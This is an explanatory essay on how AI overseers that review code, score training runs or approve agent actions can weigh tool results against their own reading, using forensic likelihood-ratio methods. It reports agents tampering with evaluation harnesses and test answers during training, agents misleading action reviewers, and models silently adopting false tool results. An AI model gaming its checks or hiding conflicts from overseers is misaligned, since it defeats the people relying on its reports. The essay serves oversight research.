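# How AI overseers should combine tool outputs with their own judgment

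## The overseer's task and what forensic science offers

An AI overseer is an AI model that judges whether another AI system's work or conduct is acceptable. It may review code written by a coding agent, score answers while a new model is in training, or decide whether an agent may run a command. Companies use overseers because people cannot review everything AI systems do. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that by October 2025, OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

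An overseer can examine the work directly by reading the code, following the argument, or going through the log of what the agent did. The verdict it reaches this way, before or apart from any tool, is its own reading. It can also run a test suite, query a database, search the web or call another model, and whatever such a tool returns is a tool result. The two often disagree. Models tend to adopt tool results even when those results are wrong, but an overseer that ignored its tools would lose evidence it cannot get by reading. It therefore needs a way to decide how much weight to give each in the case at hand. Forensic scientists have long faced nearly the same problem and have written procedures for it.

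### Where overseers work

Code review shows the overseer's task in its simplest form. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models a bug report, the project's code and a patch (a proposed change) that an agent had written to fix the bug. Each model could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix. It then had to answer pass or fail.

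In training, the overseer's verdict on each attempt at a task becomes a reward, and the model shifts towards whatever scored well. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used several such scorers. For web pages, one judge operated the finished page in a live browser as a user would. For long programming tasks, an agent inspected the code over several rounds and compared it with the specification. Scoring mistakes are harmful because passing bad work teaches the model to produce more of it.

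Other overseers check an action before it runs. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and has to ask before it acts outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, described a separate agent that answers those requests in place of the user. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to this reviewer and it denied 7. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had a similar check on by default for most individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by citing a test in which the company had a vendor slip one dangerous command into the working sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

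### Why overseers call tools

A model that judges only what someone hands to it can fail in two ways, according to You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*. The decisive evidence may lie outside the text, for instance in the state of a file or in what a program does when it runs. Or the verdict may turn on a fact that the model does not know, such as the current dosage of a drug. You and colleagues write the ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item, C the context supplied with it and ŷ the verdict. Their "agentic" judge instead keeps a state s that changes as it works. It takes an action a, such as a search or a test run, receives an observation o, and updates:

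s(t+1) = u(s(t), a(t), o(t)), and at the end ŷ = g(s(T)).

The notation is general, but it shows that the difficulty lies in choosing u and g. The function u determines how much a tool result changes the overseer's judgment, and g turns everything gathered into a verdict. The survey describes many designs for both but does not settle which of them weigh evidence correctly. It notes that a judge's confidence is not necessarily accurate just because judges agree or the verdict has stopped changing.

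The survey sorts the work that tools do into four functions, which can overlap within one system:

- Adding knowledge. TALE, a fact-checking judge, searches outside sources when the evidence it already holds does not settle a claim.
- Exposing evidence. Auto-Eval Judge searches long logs for the passages that bear on a question, so that the verdict can cite them and need not rest on a general impression.
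- Testing by running. TIR-Judge executes code to check an answer. MATH-VF rewrites informal mathematics as formal statements, which critics and tools then verify step by step. A test suite belongs here.
- Judging from an interaction trace. CodeVisionary inspects a code repository, runs the program, operates its interface and searches the web, then scores the work on the record of all this.

Tools appear to improve verdicts in code review, but the broader evidence is less favorable. Trębacz et al. compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could open the whole repository and execute code. The reviewer with tools caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three models trained to judge by reasoning alone. On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two answers, the agentic judge TIR-Judge scored 83.7%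 against 73.9% for the best reasoning-only model, but the other four agentic judges scored below all three reasoning-only models. On JudgeBench, the best reasoning-only model scored slightly higher than TIR-Judge, 67.7% to 66.7%. These results suggest that access to tools does not by itself improve judgment. But the benchmarks probably understate what tools can do, because they present fixed pairs of answers and so give a judge little reason to look for outside evidence.

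Some designers deliberately keep tool results from the overseer. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported that the checker in an early version did not see what the agent's tools had returned. Anthropic later gave it selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After changes that mainly added this kind of context, the checker's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The two decisions are compatible because a web page the agent fetches can carry an attacker's instructions, while a status report the checking system obtains itself is much harder to plant.

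### The forensic examiner as a model

A forensic examiner who compares fingerprints or glass fragments has a trained eye and a set of instruments. The findings are uncertain, and the judge or jury relying on them usually cannot repeat the work or see where it went wrong. In *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*, a 2014 guide for British courts, Jackson, Aitken and Roberts warn that competence in fingerprints or medicine does not bring competence in probability, and that experts' own errors contributed to some notorious miscarriages of justice. An AI overseer is in much the same position. It has its own judgment and a set of tools, and a developer or a training process acts on its verdict without redoing the check.

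The main international standard for forensic science is ISO 21043. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) describes its five parts: vocabulary; the recovery, transport and storage of items; analysis; interpretation; and reporting. The last two, both published in June 2025, matter most here. The interpretation part covers every forensic discipline and includes both opinions based directly on human judgement and opinions based on a statistical model (ISO, 2025). The standard is attractive for AI because one set of requirements covers both kinds of opinion. An overseer's own reading resembles an expert's judgement, since nobody can fully inspect how it arose, while a tool with measured error rates is closer to a statistical model.

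The same scope statement makes an exception for observations that directly answer the question, which need no interpretation. A chemist whose method can reliably identify a substance may simply name it. Similarly, if the question is whether a program compiles, compiling it settles the matter. Passing the developers' tests, however, doesn't establish that a patch fixes a bug. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of a widely used coding benchmark, calls these tests necessary but insufficient, because a correct patch must pass them but an incorrect one may pass too. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, makes a similar distinction. It treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but "None of the material was present" as not necessarily one. Likewise, an overseer who sees that all the tests passed can't conclude from that alone that the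 patch works.

The standard's other requirements are fairly ordinary. Its interpretation part requires documented methods that suit their intended use, and a recorded technical justification for any departure from them (ISO, 2025). Its reporting part aims for reports that are "accurate, clear, transparent, complete, unambiguous, impartial", and bars examiners from reporting beyond their expertise or what the available information can support (ISO, 2025). Morrison and colleagues also want methods that other people can reproduce, that resist bias by design, that express the weight of a finding as a likelihood ratio (how much more probable the finding is if one statement is true than if its rival is), and that have passed tests under real casework conditions.

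Not all forensic laboratories meet these standards. The Forensic Science Regulator convened the group that drafted the British guidance because of "longstanding inconsistencies" in how practitioners interpret and communicate findings. The standards are therefore more worth borrowing than the profession's habits. Nobody appears to have applied ISO 21043 as a whole to AI overseers, so it is an inference that the standards would carry over, and each step of that inference needs separate evidence from AI systems.

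### The expert and the fact-finder

In court, the expert states how strong the findings are as evidence, and the fact-finder decides what happened. FIRMS's *Interpretation Guide* (2020) defines the fact-finder as the part of a tribunal with the duty to decide questions of fact. This is normally the judge or jury. The Forensic Science Regulator is strict about this division. An expert may say how much more probable the observations would be if one statement were true than if a rival statement were true. This does not mean the first statement is more likely to be true than its rival, because that also depends on all the other evidence, some of which the expert has never seen.

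An AI overseer may act as an expert, a fact-finder, or both. OpenAI's code reviewer is an expert because it comments on code and the programmer decides what to do. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The agent that approves or denies actions in Codex is a fact-finder because its decision takes effect at once. An overseer that supplies training rewards is both, because it weighs the evidence and its score is used in training without further review.

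The distinction is worth keeping even when one model does both jobs, because the same evidence can justify different decisions. Trębacz and colleagues want the checks used in training to catch as many errors as possible, and they accept false alarms as the price. A reviewer that addresses human programmers needs the opposite balance, since people stop reading a noisy one. They express the value of showing a comment as

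P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

The probabilities in this expression depend on the evidence, while the costs C depend on who will use the answer and for what. A bare "fail" from an overseer mixes the two, so the reader cannot tell whether the evidence was strong or the overseer was merely being careful. A bare "pass" may lead teams to treat a clean review as a guarantee, which Trębacz and colleagues call a serious risk.

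### Where the comparison fails

An AI overseer is cheaper than a human examiner and, unlike her, can review a case again with no memory of the first review. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.30 in model fees, about nine cents each, and 270 by the smaller Haiku 5.5 cost $1.23. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing experts without their knowledge on cases with known answers, but concedes that such tests are difficult to administer. At these prices, a developer can run an overseer on thousands of such cases. The developer can also show the same patch to two fresh copies, one with the test result and one without it, and measure how far the result moves the verdict. In this respect, AI overseers could satisfy the forensic standards better than most laboratories do. However, copies of one model share its blind spots, so agreement among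 ten reruns is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate experts.

The other difference works against the overseer, which has much less reason than a forensic laboratory to assume that its instruments are sound. Criminals sometimes stage a scene or wipe a surface, but a glass fragment does not adapt to the laboratory that examines it, whereas a coding agent can edit the tests that will judge it. When the Qwen Team reviewed the behaviour of one of its models during training, it found tampering with the evaluation harness, the code that runs and scores the tests, in 8.25% of attempts, and tampering with the tests' expected answers in 3.69%. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, since training on an imperfect score rewards whatever the score wrongly accepts. Overseers that only guard actions are vulnerable too. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review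 could be misled into approving commands, and their system halts an agent after repeated denials to make it less likely that the agent will game the reviewer.

### The patch case

An invented case illustrates the procedure. A company's software exports customer records to a plain text file with comma-separated columns. A user reports that names containing a comma, such as "Smith, Jr.", spill into the next column, and asks that every name stay in its own column. A coding agent writes a patch that puts quotation marks around any name containing a comma, and says it has fixed the bug. The overseer runs the test suite, which includes several names with commas, and every test passes.

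The overseer has also read the patch and judged it to be wrong. If a name contains both a comma and a quotation mark, as when a customer writes a nickname in quotes, the quotation mark would close the quotation early and break the row. The tests include no such name. But the overseer could be mistaken, because another part of the program may already handle quotation marks before the patched lines run. The overseer reports to the maintainer responsible for the code, who will decide whether to merge the patch into the product.

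Real disagreements of this kind are common enough to matter. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests for one benchmark later rejected 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests. Readings go wrong too. Most of the false alarms that the study's AI reviewers raised concerned behaviour that the official fix shares. Much also depends on what "works" means. For 32 of the 55 patches the study classed as wrong, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. In the export case, the two propositions are that the patch works and that it does not, where "works" means that every name stays in its own column, as the user asked.

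## What models do when a tool contradicts them

When a tool result conflicts with a model's own answer, the model may drop a correct answer for a false result, or dismiss a correct result and keep its mistake. Both errors are common, and an instruction that reduces one can increase the other. Researchers have measured these errors mostly in models that were answering questions rather than judging another system's work.

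### Adopting a false result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and falsified what the tools returned.

- Web search. The models answered 418 factual questions and chose their own search queries. Another model rewrote the real search results so that they supported a fixed wrong answer. Asked for the German chancellor, for example, a model would find pages naming Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.
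- A sub-agent, meaning a second model that does part of the job and reports back. The models had to summarise documents and could send each one to the sub-agent. It returned a five-sentence summary with one false headline claim, such as that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses convolution in place of attention.
- A code executor. The models solved 300 arithmetic problems by writing Python code. The code ran properly, but the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by r = 1 + p/100, with p between 1 and 100, and reversed the sign in half the cases. The result was therefore off by anything from 1% to a factor of two.

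The study's two measures are fractions of runs. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer uses the false content, out of all runs in which a tool returned it. A high adoption rate does not prove over-reliance, because a model that has never heard of the current chancellor has good reason to believe a search engine. The override rate is therefore the adoption rate on only those items that the model gets right without the tool, in at least two of three attempts. (The name refers to the tool's answer displacing the model's, not to a model setting a tool result aside.)

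| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B both solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4% of the false outputs and Muse adopted 4.9%. Being able to find the right answer is evidently not enough to keep a model from accepting a wrong one. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the falsified pages.

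The models screened results to some extent. They adopted 56.3% of false numbers with the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, and they adopted false sums far less often than false logarithms. But when the search results gave an answer to a different question, such as "11" for a question about the German chancellor, the models still adopted it 12.6% of the time.

In arithmetic, it also mattered how the false number reached the model. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false outputs from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user's message stated the same numbers. Search and the sub-agent showed no such gap. Yang and colleagues caution that the two setups differed in more than presentation. For example, the code executor prompt told the model to use the tool to solve the problem. An overseer told to run tests and report on them may be similarly inclined to accept the results.

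Models did worst when they delegated reading. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. They adopted its false claims 94.7% of the time, with an override rate of 91.9%. Some of the answers they seemed to know beforehand must have been lucky guesses, since they got only 40.3% right without the report and chance alone gives 25%. Still, an overseer that sends a long log to another model and reads only the summary is in much the same position.

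Stronger models did somewhat better. Yang and colleagues ran 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the false answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is small (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate is 13.6% to 54.5%), and developers have since released stronger models.

The most important finding for oversight is that the models rarely told the user about a conflict. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning that something was wrong. Without Muse, which warned in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. The GPT models' reasoning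 rarely mentioned a conflict, although the researchers could read only summaries of it. The Qwen models, at least, usually noticed the conflict and worked out the right number, but then reported the wrong one without comment. In such cases, someone who reads only an overseer's verdict would not learn that there had been a conflict.

### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Yang and colleagues tested three extra instructions on six of the models. "Compare" told the model to compare the tool result with its prior knowledge and the task's constraints before answering. "Verify" told it to run one substantively different check, rather than just repeat the original call, whenever a result conflicted with what it knew. "Disclose" told it to state the competing claims in its answer and give the basis for each. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy with honest tool results, then the adoption rate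 for false ones.

| Tool | No extra instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Compare reduced adoption the most in search and in the sub-agent task, but it also lowered accuracy when the tool was right, probably because it adds no evidence. It gives more weight to the model's memory, which helps the model reject wrong results but also leads it to reject correct ones when its memory is wrong. Verify has the model gather new evidence only when a result is surprising, so the model has less reason to reject correct results. Verify therefore does better overall, even though it reduces adoption modestly.

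The case against compare is a little weaker than the averages suggest. Nearly all of its accuracy loss in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while no other model lost as much as a percentage point. In the runs with falsified results, Qwen3-30B received the false answer on only 204 of 418 questions under compare, against 381 under verify. The compare instruction seems to have often led this model to skip the search and answer from memory. In the sub-agent task, the loss was spread across more models and came mainly from summaries of classic novels, where accuracy dropped from 60.0% to 49.5%. The models may have relied on their own memory of books like *Moby-Dick* instead of the sub-agent's accurate summaries.

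Verify also had little chance of succeeding in these tests, because the researchers falsified the second check too. A new search returned the same wrong answer, and a new calculation was off by the same factor. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) varied whether the false result persisted across retries in 118 data-analysis tasks, where false results lowered agents' success by 26 to 39 percentage points. Ordinary retries helped when only one result was false. Agents still adopted the false result after checking when it came back on each retry, which suggests that a second check is useful to the extent that it can fail differently from the first.

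The model also has to carry out the check. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested mathematical agents on plausible but false results and found that a compulsory check restored accuracy to 100%. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed at 80% because the agents seldom checked. An instruction like "verify" leaves that decision to the model, so a system that triggers the check automatically may do better.

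Checks can also discard good results. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an automatic filter sampled each search result twice and kept it only if the two versions shared at least half of their combined vocabulary. With 30% of results corrupted, the filter let no corrupted result through but kept only 527 of 1,043. That is close to 0.7² = 0.49, the chance that both samples are uncorrupted, so the filter was evidently discarding many good results because the other sample was corrupted. It raised a Qwen model's scores by 0.5 to 5.9 points but lowered a Llama model's by 1.7 to 4.8. A plain instruction to be sceptical raised both models' scores, by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

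Labelling a search result as unreliable had little effect on whether models adopted it. Yang and colleagues attached a reliability label to each falsified search result and told six models to take it into account. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "Low" and 74.9% with "High", against 75.4% with no label. With numerical labels, it was 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. When the researchers attached the labels without telling the models to consider them, they found no reliable effect. Every one of these results was false, so a model that took "Low" seriously should have rejected far more of them. If overseers behave the same way, telling one that its test suite often passes bad patches will not make it discount a pass by the right amount.

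Yang and colleagues also tried four ways of training the habit out:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates successful runs, cost accuracy in all three models tested. Adding runs that resisted a false result did not reliably help. In GPT-OSS-20B this version raised adoption from 68.8% to 78.6% and cut accuracy with honest results from 94.5% to 85.6%.
- Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses to the same false result and favours the one that resists. It lowered adoption in all three models, by 1.1 to 4.7 points, with accuracy losses of up to 1.7 points.
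- Group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether the tool was honest or not. Accuracy held up, but adoption fell in one model and rose slightly in two.
- On-policy distillation trains a model on its own answers to match a teacher model's probabilities. Accuracy with honest results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly.

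These experiments used only about 200 to 1,200 training examples each, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with a full training run.

The last remedy acts on the model's internal state. The researchers recorded activations (the numbers a network computes as it works) just after a code result arrived, and trained a simple classifier to tell honest results from false ones that the model went on to accept. In three models, the classifier separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random false case above a random honest one) of at least 0.993. The activations therefore contained information that a result was false even when the model accepted it.

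That information was harder to use. Activation steering adds the average difference between the "false" and "honest" activations to the model's activations while it writes. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B's adoption fell from 58% to 45% and its accuracy on false results rose from 23% to 29%, while its accuracy on honest results did not fall. The same setting lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption slightly but cut its accuracy on false results from 17% to 7%, so the model was giving other wrong answers in place of the tool's. At the highest strength, Qwen3-30B got only 10% right even with honest results.

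### Dismissing a correct result

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found models erring in the opposite direction. It studied open models that solve mathematics problems by alternating written reasoning with Python code. A language model checked more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between the reasoning and the code. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a contradiction, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning rather than the code.

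Xu and colleagues use the term "Tool Ignored" for the worst case, in which the tool's output is correct but the model disregards it and gives a wrong answer. In their example, a model had to find a², where a is the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The code returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18. Such errors made up at least 15% of wrong answers for each of four models on each of four datasets.

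Their remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, decides whether to trust a result by how confident the model was when it wrote the code. For a block of n tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), the confidence is

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any candidate for the i-th token. If C is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. Below 0.96, the inserted sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its line of reasoning. Because C is a geometric mean, one hesitation can tip a short program. With nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.5, C is about 0.957 and the model must reconsider. The same hesitation among a hundred tokens leaves C at about 0.983, so a serious doubt can disappear in a long program.

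The method raised eight models' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool-32B improved the most, from 61.7% to 69.2%. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. Accuracy fell with a much lower threshold, which made the model accept every result, and with a much higher one, which made it reject them all. Xu and colleagues tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, with code as the only tool.

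C measures the quality of the question put to the tool and contains no information about the tool itself. That is enough when the Python interpreter returns correct results and the mistakes are in the code the model wrote. With the falsified executor that Yang and colleagues used, a model that wrote its code confidently would have been instructed to believe a wrong number. The method might suit an overseer running tests it wrote itself, but it offers no protection against a test suite that someone else wrote badly or altered.

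Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked at errors in both directions. They asked each model the same question twice, once using only its memory and once using only tools, and counted a conflict whenever the answers differed. The conflict rate ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and conflicts were most frequent in mathematics.

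They then asked the model to settle each conflict. Memory bias is the probability of keeping the remembered answer when the tool was right, and tool bias is the probability of choosing the tool's answer when memory was right. GPT-4o scored 41.9% on memory bias and 41.7% on tool bias, so it chose the wrong source almost as often as random guessing would. Three weaker models almost never deferred wrongly to the tool (0.2% at most) but wrongly kept their own answer in 16.4% to 51.4% of cases. These figures need some caution because the paper's discussion sometimes treats them as shares of all responses. In about 30% of GPT-4o's conflicts, both answers were wrong, so choosing between them could not produce a correct one.

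Cheng and colleagues found that a prompt warning of possible misinformation lowered the conflict rate by only 0.3 to 4.3 points, while retrieving additional documents lowered it by 1.9 to 19.7 points. The conflict rate counts disagreements, though, and a model can agree with its tools more often without becoming more accurate.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent contradiction between these findings comes from differences in the tools. In the main experiments by Yang and colleagues, every tool result that counted was false, so deferring was always a mistake. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the interpreter returned the code's true output, so deferring was a mistake only when the model had written bad code. How far a model ought to defer depends on how often its tool is wrong in actual use, which neither set of experiments was designed to measure.

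The studies also count different things. An adoption rate covers every run in which the false content appeared, whereas the "Tool Ignored" share covers only wrong answers. A model could defer to its tools nearly always and still have ignored them in a fair share of its few errors. The studies also used different models. Xu and colleagues tested models trained specifically to reason through mathematics, and the models Cheng and colleagues tested are now old.

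How much a single model relies on a passage of text also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts constant and changed only what the model had to do with the passage. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage matched that knowledge, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was far-fetched, because it still relied on the passage. When told to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower on far-fetched contradictions than on passages that matched its knowledge, because it used that knowledge despite the instruction. Repeating the passage made models follow it more. The study tested passages in a prompt, not tool results, but its findings make it doubtful that a model has one fixed level of trust that a developer could raise or lower.

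### Evidence from models acting as overseers

The percentages above should not carry over directly to overseers. A model answering a question relies on memory or mental arithmetic, while an overseer has the work in front of it and can point to the line that looks wrong. The tool result also bears less directly on the verdict, because a search engine returns an answer, whereas an overseer told that "all tests passed" must still decide what that implies about the work. Both differences might make an overseer less likely to abandon its own reading. But the arithmetic tests give little reason to expect this, since models there abandoned calculations they could do correctly themselves.

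*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested whether AI verifiers accept false answers when a tool's output is misleading. The tools came from a research assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents, so it reported "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, when there were 4,772 matches. Jeffries wrote false answers, such as that the archive held exactly 20, and had three AI verifiers judge whether the tool's output supported them. The verifiers accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the original kind of wording, which left out search limits, result caps or the fact that a number was an estimate. They rejected all 90 when the wording included this information. Clearer wording helped much less with a fourth fault, where one type of identification number could be mistaken for another.

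Accepting the answers was defensible in one sense, because the verifiers had to judge only whether the tool output supported each answer. Jeffries therefore ran a control on 46 false answers that agents had actually given, with two verdicts on each. When Jeffries asked the verifiers whether the answer was correct but showed them only the tool output, they got 90 of the 92 verdicts wrong. With the missing facts but the original question, they got 56 wrong. With both the missing facts and the new question, they got none wrong.

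Overseers also err by relying too much on their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a false one. A judge following its instructions should accept whatever matches the false reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop nearly disappeared when the swapped reference happened to match what the judge already believed, which suggests that the judge's own knowledge caused it. Reasoning before the verdict seemed to help. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the same questions, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The judges that failed this test disobeyed their instructions but were right about the facts, so the same behavior would sometimes be useful in an overseer. It does harm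 when the reference is newer than the model's training data.

Sun and colleagues saw the same tendency in a check of 50 answers. GPT-4o marked one answer wrong for repeating dangerous dental advice, although the advice came from the source text and the task was to judge whether the answer agreed with the reference answer.

Tools still help overseers on average, so these problems don't justify taking them away. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that could search the web and inspect the files, databases and applications an agent had worked on with judges that only read the record. Access to tools raised the F1 score by 0.13 on average, but the average with tools was still only 0.72. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of good items it passed.

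These results suggest that an overseer could err in either direction in the patch case. It could treat the clean test run as complete, as the verifiers treated "Found 20 document(s)", and pass the patch even after describing the quotation-mark flaw in its reasoning. It could also keep judging the patch flawed when it is fine. None of these experiments recorded an overseer's assessment of a piece of work before showing it a contrary test result, so how often overseers abandon correct verdicts is still unknown.

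## Measuring what each signal is worth

How much a passing test should change an overseer's confidence depends on how often the tests pass good work and how often they pass bad work. A developer can count both. Forensic scientists turn such counts into a likelihood ratio. The calculation is easiest to follow one signal at a time, as if the overseer had only a test result or only its own reading. The patch case and the rates given for it below are invented.

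### Two propositions

The first step is to write down two statements that the evidence should help to decide between. They have to be mutually exclusive, according to Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*. In a trial, one represents the prosecution's position and the other the defence's. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, add that the statements must cover every possibility the decision-maker takes seriously, or the resulting probabilities will not be valid. (Both are statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency.)

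"The patch works" and "the patch does not work" meet both conditions, but "the tests are right" and "the overseer is right" do not, because both can be true. The patch may handle every name in the tests and still fail on another name, as the overseer says.

The statements must also bear on the decision. The maintainer has to decide whether to merge the patch, so a pair of statements about whether it follows the project's style would be of little use, even if the evidence distinguished between them well. The overseer also needs to define "works" at this stage. If it covered only the names in the user's complaint, rather than every name, the flaw the overseer found would be irrelevant.

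### The likelihood ratio and the odds

The likelihood ratio of a finding E is

LR = P(E | the patch works) / P(E | the patch does not work),

where the vertical bar means "if". A ratio above 1 favours "works", a ratio below 1 favours "does not work", and a ratio of 1 means that the finding has no bearing on the question. An argument from the statistician I. J. Good explains why the ratio matters and not, say, the difference. Suppose the overseer also notes that the tests ran on a Tuesday, which has a probability of 1/7 whether or not the patch works. Both probabilities fall to a seventh of what they were, and so does their difference, although nobody has learned anything about the patch. Only the ratio stays the same.

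Odds are another way of writing a probability: odds = p/(1 − p), and p = odds/(1 + odds). In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR.

In the patch case, 60% of this agent's patches are good, so the prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The tests pass 95% of good patches and 30% of bad ones, which makes their false alarm rate 5% and their false pass rate 30%. A pass and a fail have separate ratios:

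LR(pass) = (1 − false alarm rate) / false pass rate = 0.95/0.30 = 3.17

LR(fail) = false alarm rate / (1 − false pass rate) = 0.05/0.70 = 0.07

The overseer's reading comes out as "wrong" for 20% of good patches and 70% of bad ones, and the same formulas apply to it.

| Finding | Probability if the patch works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance that the patch works |
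|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 83% |
| Tests fail | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Reading is "right" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 80% |
| Reading is "wrong" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 30% |

Counting patches gives the same answers. Of 1,000 patches, 600 are good and 400 are bad. 570 of the good patches and 120 of the bad ones pass the tests, so 570 of the 690 passing patches are good, or 83%.

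A fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. It multiplies the odds against the patch by 14 (1/0.0714), while a pass multiplies the odds in its favour by only 3.17. A failed test is also far stronger evidence against a patch than a reading of "wrong". The tests and the reading have the same false pass rate, so this difference comes entirely from the reading's more frequent false alarms. Accuracy figures alone (85% for the tests, 76% for the reading) would not show any of this.

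The false pass rate is the share of bad patches that pass the tests, which is easy to confuse with the share of passing patches that are bad. In the benchmark that Shen and colleagues used, stronger tests rejected 18.6% of the patches that had passed the original ones. In the patch case, the corresponding figure is 120 out of 690, or 17.4%. Both figures are shares of passing patches. Calculating the false pass rate also requires knowing how many bad patches the original tests caught.

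The prior odds can matter as much as the evidence. If 90% of the agent's patches were good, the prior odds would be 9 to 1, and a patch the overseer judged wrong would still have a 72% chance of working. Rejecting every such patch would mostly discard good work.

The ratio also depends on how the bad patches go wrong. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, write out what happens when a proposition covers several scenarios. Each side of the ratio becomes a weighted average,

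LR = (Σ wᵢLᵢ) / (Σ vⱼMⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the probability of the finding under the i-th way the first proposition could be true and wᵢ is that scenario's share. Mⱼ and vⱼ are the same for the second proposition. Suppose a quarter of the agent's bad patches have faults that no test touches, so that they pass 95% of the time just as good ones do, and the other three quarters pass 8.3% of the time. The average is the 30% used above. Against the first group a pass is worth nothing (0.95/0.95 = 1), and against the second it is worth 11.4. If a new version of the agent made subtler mistakes, so that half of its bad patches were of the untested kind, a pass would be worth only 1.8, although nobody had changed the tests.

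The overseer suspects the export patch has a flaw of a kind the tests don't cover. The figure of 3.17 is correct for a pass considered on its own, but it would mislead anyone who already had reason to suspect that flaw.

### The overseer's own reading

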